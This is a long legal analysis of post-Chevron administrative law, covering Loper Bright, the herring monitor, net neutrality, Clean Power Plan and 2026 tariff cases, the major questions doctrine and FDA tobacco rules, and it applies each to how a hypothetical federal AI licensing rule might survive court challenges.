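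When a statute grants discretion in one of these ways, the court still decides how far that discretion extends. Within those limits, it asks only whether the agency reasoned properly, which is a much easier test to pass.

The Court also protected earlier rulings. If a court upheld a particular agency action under Chevron, a challenger cannot reopen the case merely because the Court has since ended Chevron deference. This protection would not help the first AI licensing rule, which would have no earlier ruling to rely on.

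### The same rule without Chevron

The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. On July 15, 2025, Judge Smith, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, upheld the herring rule again, this time without deferring to the Service. He began with the clause that lets a plan require observers. The boat owners accepted that the Service could make them carry a monitor and objected only to paying for it. Smith thought this argument would be hard to win because the government does not normally reimburse companies for the cost of following a regulation.

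He then turned to a catch-all at the end of the same list of powers, which allows a plan to include other measures that are "necessary and appropriate" for managing the fishery. Smith read this as granting the kind of broad discretion Roberts had described. He also found support in a clause that lets the Service punish owners who fail to pay for observer services. Like the First Circuit in 2023, he thought the penalty would make no sense if Congress had not expected owners to pay. The owners answered that the penalty applied only to foreign vessels, but the clause does not say that.

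The New Civil Liberties Alliance, the legal group that represents the Rhode Island owners, appealed. Its announcement, *Relentless v. Dept. of Commerce Notice of Appeal* (2025), accuses the judge of treating silence in the statute as a source of power. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026) argues that to "carry" a monitor means to transport one and perhaps to bear incidental costs such as meals, but not to pay a salary. It also argues that a catch-all covers only measures similar to the ones listed before it, and that if "necessary and appropriate" includes paying the government's monitors, nothing obvious limits what else the Service could charge for.

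The point about the catch-all is the strongest of these. Smith said that the owners' view would leave the clause with no effect, but under a narrower reading it could still cover new kinds of gear restriction or reporting. The penalty clause is a problem for the owners, however, and they need a better explanation of it than the one Smith rejected. Reasonable judges could side with either party, even though all of them are now looking for the single best reading.

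The appeal was before the First Circuit in January 2026, while the D.C. Circuit had put the Washington case on hold. The government may end the dispute before the courts rule. E&E News' *NOAA Fisheries wants to ditch Atlantic herring monitors* reports that on May 1, 2026, the head of the Service wrote to the New England council asking it to reconsider its decision to keep the programme, and warned that the Commerce Secretary might step in if it refused. The letter, quoted in Saving Seafood (2026), calls the monitoring requirements "unused provisions that are not achieving their intended goals". The New England Fishery Management Council (2026) put the request on the agenda for its June meeting.

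According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026), the letter relies on an executive order about making American seafood more competitive and does not mention the end of Chevron deference. The first Trump administration issued the rule, the Biden administration defended it at the Supreme Court, and the second Trump administration won the 2025 ruling and then asked for the rule to be withdrawn. An AI licensing rule that spent as long in court could also outlast the administration that wanted it.

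### Two AI clauses under the new test

Suppose Congress passes an act that says, "The Secretary of Commerce shall oversee the safe development of advanced computing systems." The department issues a rule that forbids companies from training large AI models without a licence, and a developer sues.

Under Chevron, the department's lawyers would have argued that "oversee" is ambiguous and that licensing is one reasonable way to oversee an industry, and they might well have won. Now the court has to decide for itself whether "oversee" includes the power to forbid. It would look at ordinary usage and the rest of the act. If the act also set out how to apply for permission, how to appeal a refusal and the penalty for training without a licence, that would support the department, much as the penalty clause supported the Service. If the act contained only reporting duties and a research budget, the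 best reading would probably be that the Secretary may only watch and report. The department's view would carry little extra weight because it would be new, and the major questions doctrine would further weaken its position.

Now suppose the act reads: "No company may train a covered model without a licence from the Secretary. The Secretary shall define 'covered model' by regulation, establish the procedure for applications, and attach such conditions as are appropriate to protect public safety." Congress itself imposed the licence requirement, so the developer cannot plausibly argue that the department invented it. The second sentence contains all three forms of delegation, since the department must define a term, fill in the procedure, and choose "appropriate" conditions.

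The developer could still argue that parts of the rule exceed the department's authority. If the department defined "covered model" to include any data centre large enough to train one, a court could hold that no definition of "model" can include a building. The developer could also challenge a condition requiring licence holders to pay a minimum wage, since it would have little to do with public safety. But a threshold of 10^26 training operations would fall within that authority, and the court would ask only whether the department had explained it sensibly.

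The fishing case suggests that court rulings would be hardest to predict under a statute between these two. Congress might add to the first act that the Secretary "may take any other measures necessary and appropriate" to keep AI development safe. That phrase would give the department broad discretion under Smith's reasoning, but only the power to add measures that resemble those already in the act under the boat owners' reasoning. Even a court that let the Service make boat owners pay $710 a day for monitors might hesitate to read the same phrase as a power to stop a company from training a model at all.

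### The 2024 net neutrality order

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lost a much broader set of rules, those on net neutrality, under the new test. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking a website, slowing it down, or taking money to deliver one company's data faster than another's. The FCC's power to impose this on broadband companies depended on which of two definitions, both enacted by Congress in 1996, their service fit. A "telecommunications service" sends users' information from place to place without changing it, and the FCC can regulate it as strictly as a telephone line. An "information service" offers a capability for acquiring, storing, retrieving or otherwise handling information, and the FCC has far less power over it.

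Broadband has some features of both information services and telecommunications services, which are regulated more strictly. The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, moved broadband to the stricter category in 2015, moved it back in late 2017, and returned it to the stricter category in 2024. Courts upheld the first three decisions in 2005, 2016 and 2019, each time under Chevron. The statute's definitions hadn't changed, but Chevron let a new FCC majority switch between permissible readings of an ambiguous statute.

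The FCC voted to propose the 2024 rules on October 19, 2023, and adopted them on April 25, 2024, just over six months later. It moved this fast partly because it was largely restoring its 2015 rules. Industry groups sued in several appeals courts, and a random draw sent the combined case to the Sixth Circuit in Ohio. The Supreme Court decided Loper Bright nine weeks after the FCC adopted the rules. In July, before the rules could take effect, the Sixth Circuit temporarily blocked them, and on August 1 it granted a stay for the rest of the case.

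On January 2, 2025, three judges set the order aside. They read the 1996 definitions for themselves and concluded that broadband providers offer an information service because they give customers the ability to retrieve information from the internet. The FCC had argued that a provider mostly carries data between customers and other companies' websites, but the judges thought it was enough that the provider makes the retrieval possible. They also rejected the FCC's separate classification of mobile broadband and noted that Loper Bright allowed them to end the agency's reversals.

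About fourteen and a half months passed between the proposal and the ruling that defeated the rule, just over eight of them after the final vote. The herring rule took 30 months to get from publication to a D.C. Circuit decision, largely because that case had to start in a district court.

The 2016 ruling in favour of the FCC upheld the 2015 order, which the FCC later repealed. The ruling therefore did not protect the new order, even though the two sets of rules were similar. An agency that withdraws a rule and later brings it back may lose the protection that Loper Bright gives to past rulings in the agency's favour.

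The FCC had explicit, undisputed authority to regulate telecommunications services, but the court read that authority as not covering broadband and struck down the rules on blocking, slowing and paid priority together. The Commerce Department would run the same risk if it based AI licensing on an older statute about, say, goods or communications equipment. Even if the statute plainly authorized licences, the case would depend on whether it covered AI models.

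The end of Chevron deference also makes some rules more stable. If a court holds that the best reading of a statute allows AI licensing, a later administration can't replace that reading by arguing that another one is reasonable. It could still repeal the rule if the statute let the department choose whether to issue one.

### How often agencies win

Two cases are too few to show how agencies usually fare, but *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examines 91 decisions from the first 14 months after Loper Bright. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group that favours stronger regulation. They counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even in the few cases where the court rejected the rule for another reason.

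| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under Chevron settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous text, with no grant of discretion | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

(The study gives the win rate for unambiguous texts as 19 percent, but four out of 19 is 21 percent.)

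Without the 18 cases about discretion, agencies won 36 of 73, or just under half. The agencies' own views of the law did not seem to help them much. In 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row, the court considered the *Skidmore* factors, such as the consistency of the agency's view. The agency won eight of those 15, or 53 percent, slightly below the rate for the whole row. A few judges used these factors against the agency, for instance because it had departed from its past practice.

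Goodwin and Holm compare the 57 percent with a 2017 study by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, who found that agencies won 77.4 percent of the time under Chevron. The comparison exaggerates the drop. The 77.4 percent covers only decisions in which the court applied Chevron, and judges had some freedom to choose whether to apply it. If they tended to invoke Chevron when they already meant to uphold the agency, the rate would be high even if the doctrine changed no outcomes. Across all the cases in that study, including those where the court used a different standard, agencies won about 71 percent. From that rate, the drop is 14 percentage points instead of 20.

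The figures for each type of case have a similar weakness. Judges may well describe the text as clear when they think the agency is wrong, and may more readily see a grant of discretion when they think it is right. The labels then partly reflect the outcome, so adding the word "appropriate" to a statute would not by itself raise an agency's chances from 55 percent to 89 percent. The sample is also small, and it is not a sample of major rules; some of the disputes were over phrases like "crime of child abuse".

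Ryan Mulvey, lead counsel for the boat owners in the Washington case, replied in *De Novo Review Is Working* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026). He accepts the numbers but considers them good news. He argues that Chevron encouraged agencies to go beyond their statutes, and that agencies' lower win rate shows courts are now correcting this. He also objects to treating ambiguity as a preliminary test, since Loper Bright tells judges to find the best reading whether or not the text is ambiguous. He denies that the cases about discretion revive Chevron under another name, because the judge must still decide the limits of the discretion a statute grants. He concedes, however, that a determined judge could manipulate those limits.

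Mulvey is right about the preliminary test, and his objection is another reason not to rely heavily on the 21 percent. His larger claim is harder to support. Agencies would win less often under a stricter standard whether their earlier readings had been overreaching or merely debatable, so we cannot infer from the fall in the win rate which they were.

The deference rule may have little effect on win rates. Agencies have won roughly 60 percent of their statutory cases in the federal appeals courts in each of the main periods since 1875: before 1937, when judges mostly decided legal questions for themselves; from 1937 to 1984, when they deferred in some cases; and under Chevron. Judges have few staff and limited time, so in routine cases they have good reason to go along with an agency that has already done the work. When they care strongly about a case, they can usually find a way to rule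 against the agency under any doctrine, as they could under Chevron by saying that the statute was clear.

But agencies adjust to how much courts defer, so a steady win rate does not prove that deference makes no difference. Suppose courts that defer uphold 90 percent of an agency's cautious readings of statutes and 60 percent of its bold ones. If the agency defends 40 cautious readings and 60 bold ones, it wins 72 of 100 cases. Then deference ends, and courts uphold only 75 percent of cautious readings and 30 percent of bold ones. With the same mix, the agency would win 48. If it switched to 90 cautious readings and ten bold ones, it would win about 70. Its win rate would hardly change, even though courts were less likely to uphold either kind of reading and the agency had given up most of its bold ones.

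Challengers adjust too, because companies are more likely to sue when they think they can win. A stricter standard may therefore bring weaker challenges into court and push the agencies' win rate back up. Economists and lawyers call these selection effects, because the cases that reach a judge are not a representative sample of agency actions, and the sample changes when the law changes.

Many of the rules and decisions in the 91 cases were probably made before agencies had adjusted to the June 2024 ruling, while government lawyers still expected deference. The lawyers drafting an AI licensing rule would know from the start that courts will interpret the statute themselves. They could leave out the provisions with the weakest support in the statute's text, which would improve the rule's chances in court but might leave it covering fewer models than the department wanted.

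## The Clean Power Plan, the 2025 tariffs and the major questions doctrine

The Clean Power Plan, a 2015 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, never took effect, whereas the herring rule remained in place through five years of lawsuits. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before any court had decided whether it was lawful, the next President's EPA repealed it, and in June 2022 the Court held that EPA had lacked the power to issue it. The Court relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. An AI licensing rule based on an old, general statute would probably face the same doctrine. But the justices disagree about how the doctrine works, as they showed when they struck down President Trump's tariffs in February 2026.

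### A stay and a change of President

Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act lets EPA limit some kinds of pollution from existing plants. EPA must base the limit on the "best system of emission reduction" that it finds adequately demonstrated. Chief Justice Roberts recounts in the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) that EPA had used this provision only a handful of times since 1970, each time basing the limit on equipment or practices that an individual plant could adopt, such as filters for acid mist.

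Under EPA's Clean Power Plan, coal plants would burn coal more efficiently, gas plants would take over some of their production, and wind and solar would replace some coal and gas power. Most of the cut in emissions would come from the shifts to gas, wind and solar. EPA projected that coal's share of the country's electricity could fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030. It set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them by improving its own equipment. The owner would have to produce less, invest in cleaner plants, or buy credits from a company that had cut its emissions.

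EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan in June 2014 and published the final rule in October 2015, 16 months later. Dozens of challengers, including 27 states, sued in the D.C. Circuit on the day of publication. That court refused to suspend the rule, but the Supreme Court granted a stay in February 2016. Justice Kagan later wrote that the Court had never before stayed a regulation that a lower court was still reviewing. The D.C. Circuit heard the case but had not decided it when President Trump took office in January 2017, 15 months after the final rule. The court agreed to the new administration's request to wait while EPA reconsidered the rule, and later dismissed the case. EPA repealed the plan in 2019 and replaced it with a much weaker rule.

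The stay and the election together did more damage to the rule than either would have done alone. Without the stay, the states would have started work on their plans in 2016, and the rule would have been in force during the two years or more that the new administration took to repeal it. Without the change of President, the D.C. Circuit would have issued a judgment. The timing was also unlucky for EPA, because the 15 months between the rule's publication and the inauguration were slightly less than that court's current median of 17 months for an agency appeal. If a challenge to an AI licensing rule took 17 months, a rule published after August 2027 would still be in the D.C. Circuit when the next President takes office in January 2029.

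Repealing a rule has legal risks too. EPA justified its 2019 repeal of the Clean Power Plan by arguing that the Clean Air Act did not allow the plan. On January 19, 2021, the D.C. Circuit rejected that reading and threw out both the repeal and the replacement rule. An administration that wanted to repeal an AI licensing rule would therefore be safer giving policy reasons as well as legal ones, if the statute left it free to keep or repeal the rule.

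The Biden administration did not want to reinstate the Clean Power Plan. Market forces had moved power companies away from coal, so they had already met the plan's national emissions target without it, and EPA intended to write a new rule. The D.C. Circuit agreed to leave the plan's repeal in place temporarily, but the Supreme Court took the case anyway. The Congressional Research Service (2022) explains that the states could still appeal because the D.C. Circuit's judgment purported to revive the plan, and EPA's promise not to enforce it did not end the dispute. Justice Kagan considered the Court's decision an advisory opinion on a rule that applied to nobody. The Court ruled on June 30, 2022, eight years after EPA proposed the plan.

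### The test and what satisfies it

Roberts, writing for six justices, accepted that the words of the Clean Air Act could be stretched to cover the Clean Power Plan. He held that a plausible reading, which might have given EPA a good chance in an ordinary case, is not enough in "extraordinary cases", and he gave several reasons for treating the plan as one.

EPA was claiming an unheralded power. In more than four decades, it had never based a Section 111 limit on moving production from one kind of plant to another, and it found the power to do so in a little-used provision that Congress had written to fill gaps. The plan also transformed EPA's role. Before 2015, EPA used the section to make sure that each plant ran cleanly, and it could require nothing more of a plant that did. Under the new reading, it could decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. The economic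 and political stakes were also vast. In its own modelling, EPA projected billions of dollars in costs, the closure of dozens of coal plants and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs.

Two other facts counted against EPA. Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected carbon-trading schemes similar to the plan. EPA had told Congress in a budget request that understanding the electricity system required expertise the agency had not traditionally needed.

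The government argued that the statute limited EPA's authority, since the agency could not order a shift that was exorbitantly costly or that threatened the electricity supply. Roberts thought this made the problem worse, because EPA alone would decide how high energy prices could go. The Supreme Court looked at how far the claimed authority could reach as well as at how EPA had used it, so the Commerce Department could expect the same answer if it defended an AI licensing rule by promising to refuse very few licences.

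Once a case raises a major question, the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization", and EPA pointed to the word "system". Roberts agreed that shifting production between plants could be called a system, but said that almost anything could, and that without context the word was "an empty vessel". The table compares the wording in six cases where the government claimed a broad power. The 1976 case predates the doctrine, but the Court discussed it at length in 2026.

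| Words of the statute | Power the government claimed | Supreme Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Adjust the imports" of a product, and take such action as the President "deems necessary" to do so | Charge licence fees on imported oil | Allowed (1976) |
| Revoke a doctor's registration if it is "inconsistent with the public interest" | Revoke it for prescribing drugs for assisted suicide, even where state law allows that | Refused (2006) |
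| Adopt measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Ban evictions nationwide during the COVID-19 pandemic | Refused (2021) |
| Set limits using the "best system of emission reduction" | Shift electricity production away from coal | Refused (2022) |
| "Waive or modify" the rules of student-aid programmes | Cancel $430 billion of student debt | Refused (2023) |
| "Regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency | Impose tariffs of any size, on any product, for any length of time | Refused (2026) |

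The assisted-suicide case is a warning to anyone drafting a licensing rule that a statute authorizing licences for one purpose might not authorize them for another. Congress had expressly given the Attorney General power over doctors' permission to prescribe, under a very broad "public interest" standard, but the Court still refused to let him use that power to settle a national moral debate.

The statute in the 1976 case did not mention licence fees either, but it let the President take whatever action he deemed necessary to adjust imports, and the preceding subsection referred to import duties. A statute can therefore authorise a measure it doesn't name, if the surrounding text gives the agency broad discretion and shows that Congress had that kind of measure in mind.

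In a separate opinion in the 2022 case, Justice Gorsuch suggested that courts check four things: where the provision sits in the statute, how old the statute is and what problem it addressed, how the agency has read it in the past, and whether the new power fits the agency's expertise. He added that old statutes can sometimes apply to situations nobody foresaw, a point that an agency regulating AI would rely on heavily.

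### Objections to the doctrine

Kagan based her 2022 dissent on the idea that Congress leaves what it can't foresee to expert agencies, a point she made again at the Loper Bright argument. She thought this applied to large problems too. In her view, Congress had told EPA to find the best system and had set no relevant limit on what it could be. Nobody disputed that shifting production was the cheapest effective way to cut emissions.

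Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, objects to how the doctrine developed. His paper *The Major Questions Doctrine* traces it to a 2000 tobacco case, in which the Court cited the question's importance as one of several reasons to doubt that Congress had left it to the agency. Early cases of this kind only reduced the deference an agency received under Chevron. Later cases created a presumption against the agency, and Levin says the Court overstated its earlier rulings instead of justifying the change. He also argues that the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress cannot explain why the presumption applies only to major rules, since Congress has the same role in minor ones.

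People friendlier to the result in *West Virginia v. EPA* have complained about the lack of guidance. The Cato Institute's commentary on the case says that Roberts skimped on analysing the statute and left lower courts with little help. An agency drafting an AI rule faces this problem at the start, because it must choose its legal basis before it knows whether judges will consider the question major.

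In his 2026 opinion on the tariffs, Gorsuch answered some of these criticisms by arguing that courts have for centuries demanded clear authority for extraordinary powers. In 1786, for example, an English court held that a company of knife-makers could not seize a member's shoddy forks, because Parliament had given it a general power to regulate its members but no express power to confiscate their goods. Such cases support his claim that the idea is old, but they are weaker evidence about modern agencies, because a chartered company usually regulated its own trade, while an agency acts for the whole public.

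His better argument is that wrongly giving the President a power is harder to correct than wrongly denying one. Congress will probably need two-thirds of both chambers to take the power back, because the President can veto the bill. It can grant a wrongly denied power with an ordinary law, which the President would gladly sign. Levin would reply that Congress now struggles to pass ordinary laws on contested subjects, so a wrongful denial can also last for decades. Both points are true, so a judge has to decide which mistake is worse. On AI licensing, someone who fears a dangerous model would worry more about years without a rule, while someone who fears government control of a powerful technology would worry more about a power that Congress might never be able to take back.

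### The 2025 tariffs

Until 2025, recent disputes over the doctrine mostly concerned the policies of Democratic presidents. That year, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to impose the largest programme of tariffs in decades. The Act applies when the President declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes mainly from abroad. Among many other things, it lets him "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. No earlier President had used it to impose a tariff.

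On February 1, 2025, Trump ordered tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, saying they had failed to stop illegal drugs from reaching the United States. On April 2, he added a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners because of the trade deficit. He then changed the rates repeatedly, and for a time the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

That April, five small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade in New York, and two other small businesses sued in the federal district court in Washington. Both courts ruled against the government in late May. The businesses in the Washington case asked the Supreme Court on June 17 to hear it without waiting for the appeals court, according to the docket for *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2025). In the New York case, the Federal Circuit ruled against most of the tariffs on August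 29. The Supreme Court agreed in September to hear both cases, heard arguments on November 5, and decided them on February 20, 2026.

The New York case went through three courts in about ten months, less than the D.C. Circuit's median time for a single appeal. Courts can evidently move fast when the stakes are high and both sides ask them to. The President had also imposed the tariffs by executive order, without a proposal or comment period, so only about a year passed between the first order and the final ruling. An agency issuing a licensing rule under the Administrative Procedure Act could not skip the proposal and comment period, but it might get a similarly quick answer from the courts.

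The government kept collecting tariffs throughout the case because the courts had put their rulings on hold. A legal blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Gorsuch's Campy Concurrence* (2026), criticizes the justices for taking about five months to write seven opinions while importers paid every day. On the day of the ruling, the law firm Arnold & Porter estimated the total at $170 billion in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Levin later put it at more than $200 billion in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, and reported that the government was still working out the refunds. By then, Trump had reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and challengers had taken those to court too.

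A company seeking a stay of an AI licensing rule would find it easier than an importer to show irreparable harm, because the government can refund a tariff with interest but can't give back a year in which the company was forbidden to train a model. The government would answer that a dangerous model can't be recalled once released, and a court would have to weigh the two harms.

### Why the tariffs fell

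In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices agreed, on an ordinary reading of the text, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The law lists nine things the President may do, including block, regulate and prohibit, but it never mentions tariffs or duties. Other laws that let presidents set tariffs have used words like "duty" and usually limited the tariffs' size or duration. To "regulate" normally means to control something by rule, and the government could not name any statute in which that word included a power to tax. It admitted, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot tax share trading, although Congress has told the agency to regulate it.

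The government replied that if the President may ban an import, he must be able to do something milder, such as charge a fee for it. Roberts answered that a tariff is a different kind of power from a ban, not a weaker version of it, since a tariff raises money for the Treasury. The distinction helps a licensing agency somewhat, because a licence requirement forbids an activity unless the government permits it, and so resembles a ban much more than a tariff does. IEEPA lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise".

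That phrase would still be a poor basis for a general AI licensing rule. IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or one of its citizens has an interest, and it applies only during an emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad. A company that trained a model in Texas for American customers could argue that neither condition was met. The President might have a stronger case for controlling a foreign buyer's access to the model.

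Roberts also argued that the tariffs failed under the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Barrett joined that part of his opinion. He pointed out that no President had found this power in the law in the half-century since it passed, and that the tariffs would transform the President's role in trade policy. To show how much was at stake, he cited the government's own claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion.

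### The five positions

| Justices | Vote on the tariffs | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Unlawful | It applies, and rests on both the separation of powers and common sense |
| Gorsuch | Unlawful | It requires a clear statement from Congress, in order to protect Congress's lawmaking power |
| Barrett | Unlawful | It is part of reading a statute in context |
| Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson | Unlawful | The case does not need it, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
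| Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito | Lawful | It is valid, but IEEPA is clear enough, and the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs |

Gorsuch and Barrett have disagreed about the doctrine in several cases. Barrett gives the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." If the babysitter takes the children on a two-day trip to an amusement park, most people would say she went too far, even though the trip was fun. On Barrett's view, a sensible reader considers who is speaking and what they would normally leave to someone else. Gorsuch replies that the example works only because we already believe that a person acting on someone else's authority needs clear permission for anything extraordinary. The same trip might be fine if one parent had left the children with the other. He thinks Barrett's appeal to common sense relies on the rule he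 applies.

The disagreement between Gorsuch and Barrett would matter in a close case. If a judge thinks it somewhat more likely than not that an old statute allows AI licensing, the agency loses under Gorsuch's approach because the statute is not clear. The agency wins under Barrett's approach because the judge has already considered the size and novelty of the power in finding the best reading. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* (Troutner, 2026), Barrett accepts that "less obvious clues", such as a history of similar actions or an unusually large budget, may show what Congress meant.

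In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity concluded that at least five justices, and perhaps eight, now favour something like Barrett's approach. The higher figure is doubtful because it includes the three dissenters, whose opinion Gorsuch quotes as saying that the doctrine puts a "thumb on the scale", which is close to Gorsuch's own view. Even the count of five depends on Roberts, who quoted Barrett several times in 2026 but in 2022 had described the doctrine as distinct from routine interpretation.

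Sarinsky's other conclusion is more secure. He counts a majority of justices for the view that the doctrine applies only if the claimed power is unheralded, transformative and highly significant. Kavanaugh and the other two dissenters seem willing to apply it on significance alone. Gorsuch suggested in 2022 that billions of dollars in private costs could be enough, although he joined Roberts's fuller analysis in 2026. Even if all four applied the looser test, they would be one vote short of a majority. An agency could therefore hope to avoid the doctrine by showing that its rule, even if costly, is a normal use of an established power.

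Levin thinks the tariff case has weakened the doctrine. Roberts would apparently have reached the same result without it, and Barrett now describes her version as ordinary interpretation. But the three dissenters rejected the doctrine only for foreign affairs and still defend it for domestic regulation. They, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett all accept it in some form, and the same six justices struck down the Clean Power Plan. For a domestic AI licensing rule, the doctrine is probably stronger than the split over the tariffs suggests.

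Lower courts have already interpreted the tariff case differently. Troutner reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania used the major questions doctrine against the Trump administration's policy of detaining undocumented immigrants without bond hearings. A Ninth Circuit judge seemed to read the case as requiring a clear statement, while a Third Circuit judge cited Kavanaugh's dissent on a separate point, how to interpret Congress's silence. Until the Supreme Court gives a majority view, the outcome of an early challenge to an AI rule may depend on which judges hear it.

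### Emergencies and foreign affairs

A government that wanted to license AI quickly might declare an emergency and argue that the major questions doctrine should not apply. The government made that argument about IEEPA, saying that Congress writes emergency laws broadly so that the President can respond to unforeseen events. Roberts rejected it, writing, "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." He wrote that Presidents have a motive to declare emergencies, and that dozens declared under IEEPA are still in effect, including one over the Iranian hostage crisis that began more than four decades ago.

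Arnold & Porter advises that challengers can now use this part of the opinion against emergency measures and export restrictions. The firm says the plurality "held" this, but only three justices joined this part, so it does not bind lower courts. Kagan's group did not need to decide the question. However, a majority of the Court had already refused to make an exception for emergencies in the 2023 student-debt case.

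The law on foreign affairs is less settled. Kavanaugh argued that Congress often gives the President wide discretion over national security and dealings with other countries, so judges have no reason to be suspicious of broad wording. Roberts addressed only tariffs, saying that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to tax imports in peacetime. He left open how the doctrine might apply to powers that the President shares with Congress. Gorsuch suggested that the doctrine might "speak with less force" in foreign affairs, as Troutner notes. An administration that described AI models as a national security matter might therefore gain Gorsuch's vote as well as the dissenters', which would leave it one short of a majority. The national security argument would be most persuasive for rules about foreign access to models, which fall partly under export-control law. A rule that stopped an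 American company from training a model for American customers would look like domestic regulation even if the government called it a national security measure.

### An AI licensing rule under an older statute

Suppose a 1980 act lets the Commerce Department "regulate computing products to protect the public", and the department has used it only to set electrical-safety standards and order recalls of faulty machines. In 2027, the department issues a rule that requires companies to get a licence before training any AI model with more than 10^26 operations.

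A challenger could match each part of the rule to the Clean Power Plan. The department has never required anyone to ask permission before making a computing product, so the power is unheralded. The rule would also change the department's role, because companies could previously build any product that met the standards, but officials could now stop a company from building a model at all. The power to decide which companies may develop frontier AI, and when, has enormous economic and political importance. The challenger could add that Congress is considering a licensing bill but has not passed it, and that the President's June 2026 order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing in its section on advanced models. The department could cite only the word "regulate" in response to these arguments.

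The department's best defence begins with the point that an agency's long failure to use a power suggests it lacks that power only if it had reasons to use it. Presidents had plenty of occasions to impose tariffs under IEEPA between 1977 and 2025, and EPA regulated power plants for decades without ordering them to switch fuels. But the department could not have licensed frontier AI models in 1980 or 2010, because none existed. Its role has arguably stayed the same too, since it is still protecting the public from dangerous computing products and isn't taking on a subject outside its expertise, as EPA did with the electricity system. The rule would cover a handful of companies, and applying would cost little compared with training the model. The definition of "regulate" that six justices adopted in the tariff case also includes directing something "by rule or restriction", which describes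 a licence quite well.

Which argument wins depends partly on how the court measures the size of the rule. The rule is modest if the court counts only the cost of filling in applications and running tests, but huge if it counts what the department could do by refusing licences. The Supreme Court measured the Clean Power Plan and the tariffs by how far the government could take the claimed power, so the challenger has the stronger argument on this point.

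The department's past use of the statute matters even more. If it had required approval before sale for other computing products since 1980, it could present AI licensing as the same power applied to a new product, and would have a real chance of persuading a majority that the rule is neither unheralded nor transformative. That is much harder with a record of only setting standards and ordering recalls. The unpassed bill is weaker evidence than the challenger suggests, because Congress has not rejected it. If Congress voted it down and the department then issued a similar rule, the comparison with carbon trading would be close.

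In this hypothetical, the six justices who accept the doctrine would probably find that the rule raises a major question and that the word "regulate" does not clearly authorize it. To win, the department would need two of those six to disagree, plus all three justices who read such statutes more broadly. Those three might not side with it either, since they read "regulate" narrowly in the tariff case. Of the six, the department would most likely try to persuade Roberts and Barrett, and it would have to rely on the text and history of the 1980 act.

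If Congress expressly requires a licence, most of this argument disappears. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, warns that the doctrine could obstruct even a new agency that Congress had created to regulate AI. It discusses a 158-page bill that would have given a commission broad tasks in privacy, competition and national security, and the scope of those tasks could easily be disputed. It also expresses doubt that Congress could pass anything more precise, because legislators needed vague wording to win enough votes for the 1996 telecommunications law, on which both officials worked. This is a serious practical problem, but it mostly affects the parts of a bill that legislators leave vague, not an express licence requirement.

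Even explicit authority to license has limits. Gorsuch cites an 1857 Alabama case in which a town's charter expressly let it license liquor sales. The town charged $1,000 for a licence and jailed a man who sold liquor without one and didn't pay the fine. The court freed him because the price amounted to a ban, and the charter gave the town no express power to ban liquor. An AI company could make the same argument against a department that had clear authority to issue licences but set conditions no developer could meet.

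## Tobacco regulation before and after Congress gave explicit authority

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried twice to regulate tobacco. In 1996, it relied on its general powers over drugs and medical devices, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that those powers did not cover tobacco. In 2009, Congress passed an act that expressly requires companies to get the FDA's permission before they sell a new tobacco product. The FDA extended that requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the extension in 2019. Because both attempts involved the same agency and industry, they are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of explicit authority, meaning statutory text that names the power an agency is using.

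### Cigarettes as medical devices

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". It defines a device in similar terms. The FDA reasoned that nicotine alters mood and causes addiction, and that manufacturers know this and design cigarettes to deliver it. It therefore concluded that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for taking it.

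The FDA proposed its rule on August 11, 1995, and received more than 700,000 comments, its most ever on any subject. It still published the final rule just over a year later, on August 28, 1996. The rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, restricted vending machines to adult-only places, and limited most print advertisements to black-and-white text. It did not ban cigarettes or require a licence to sell them.

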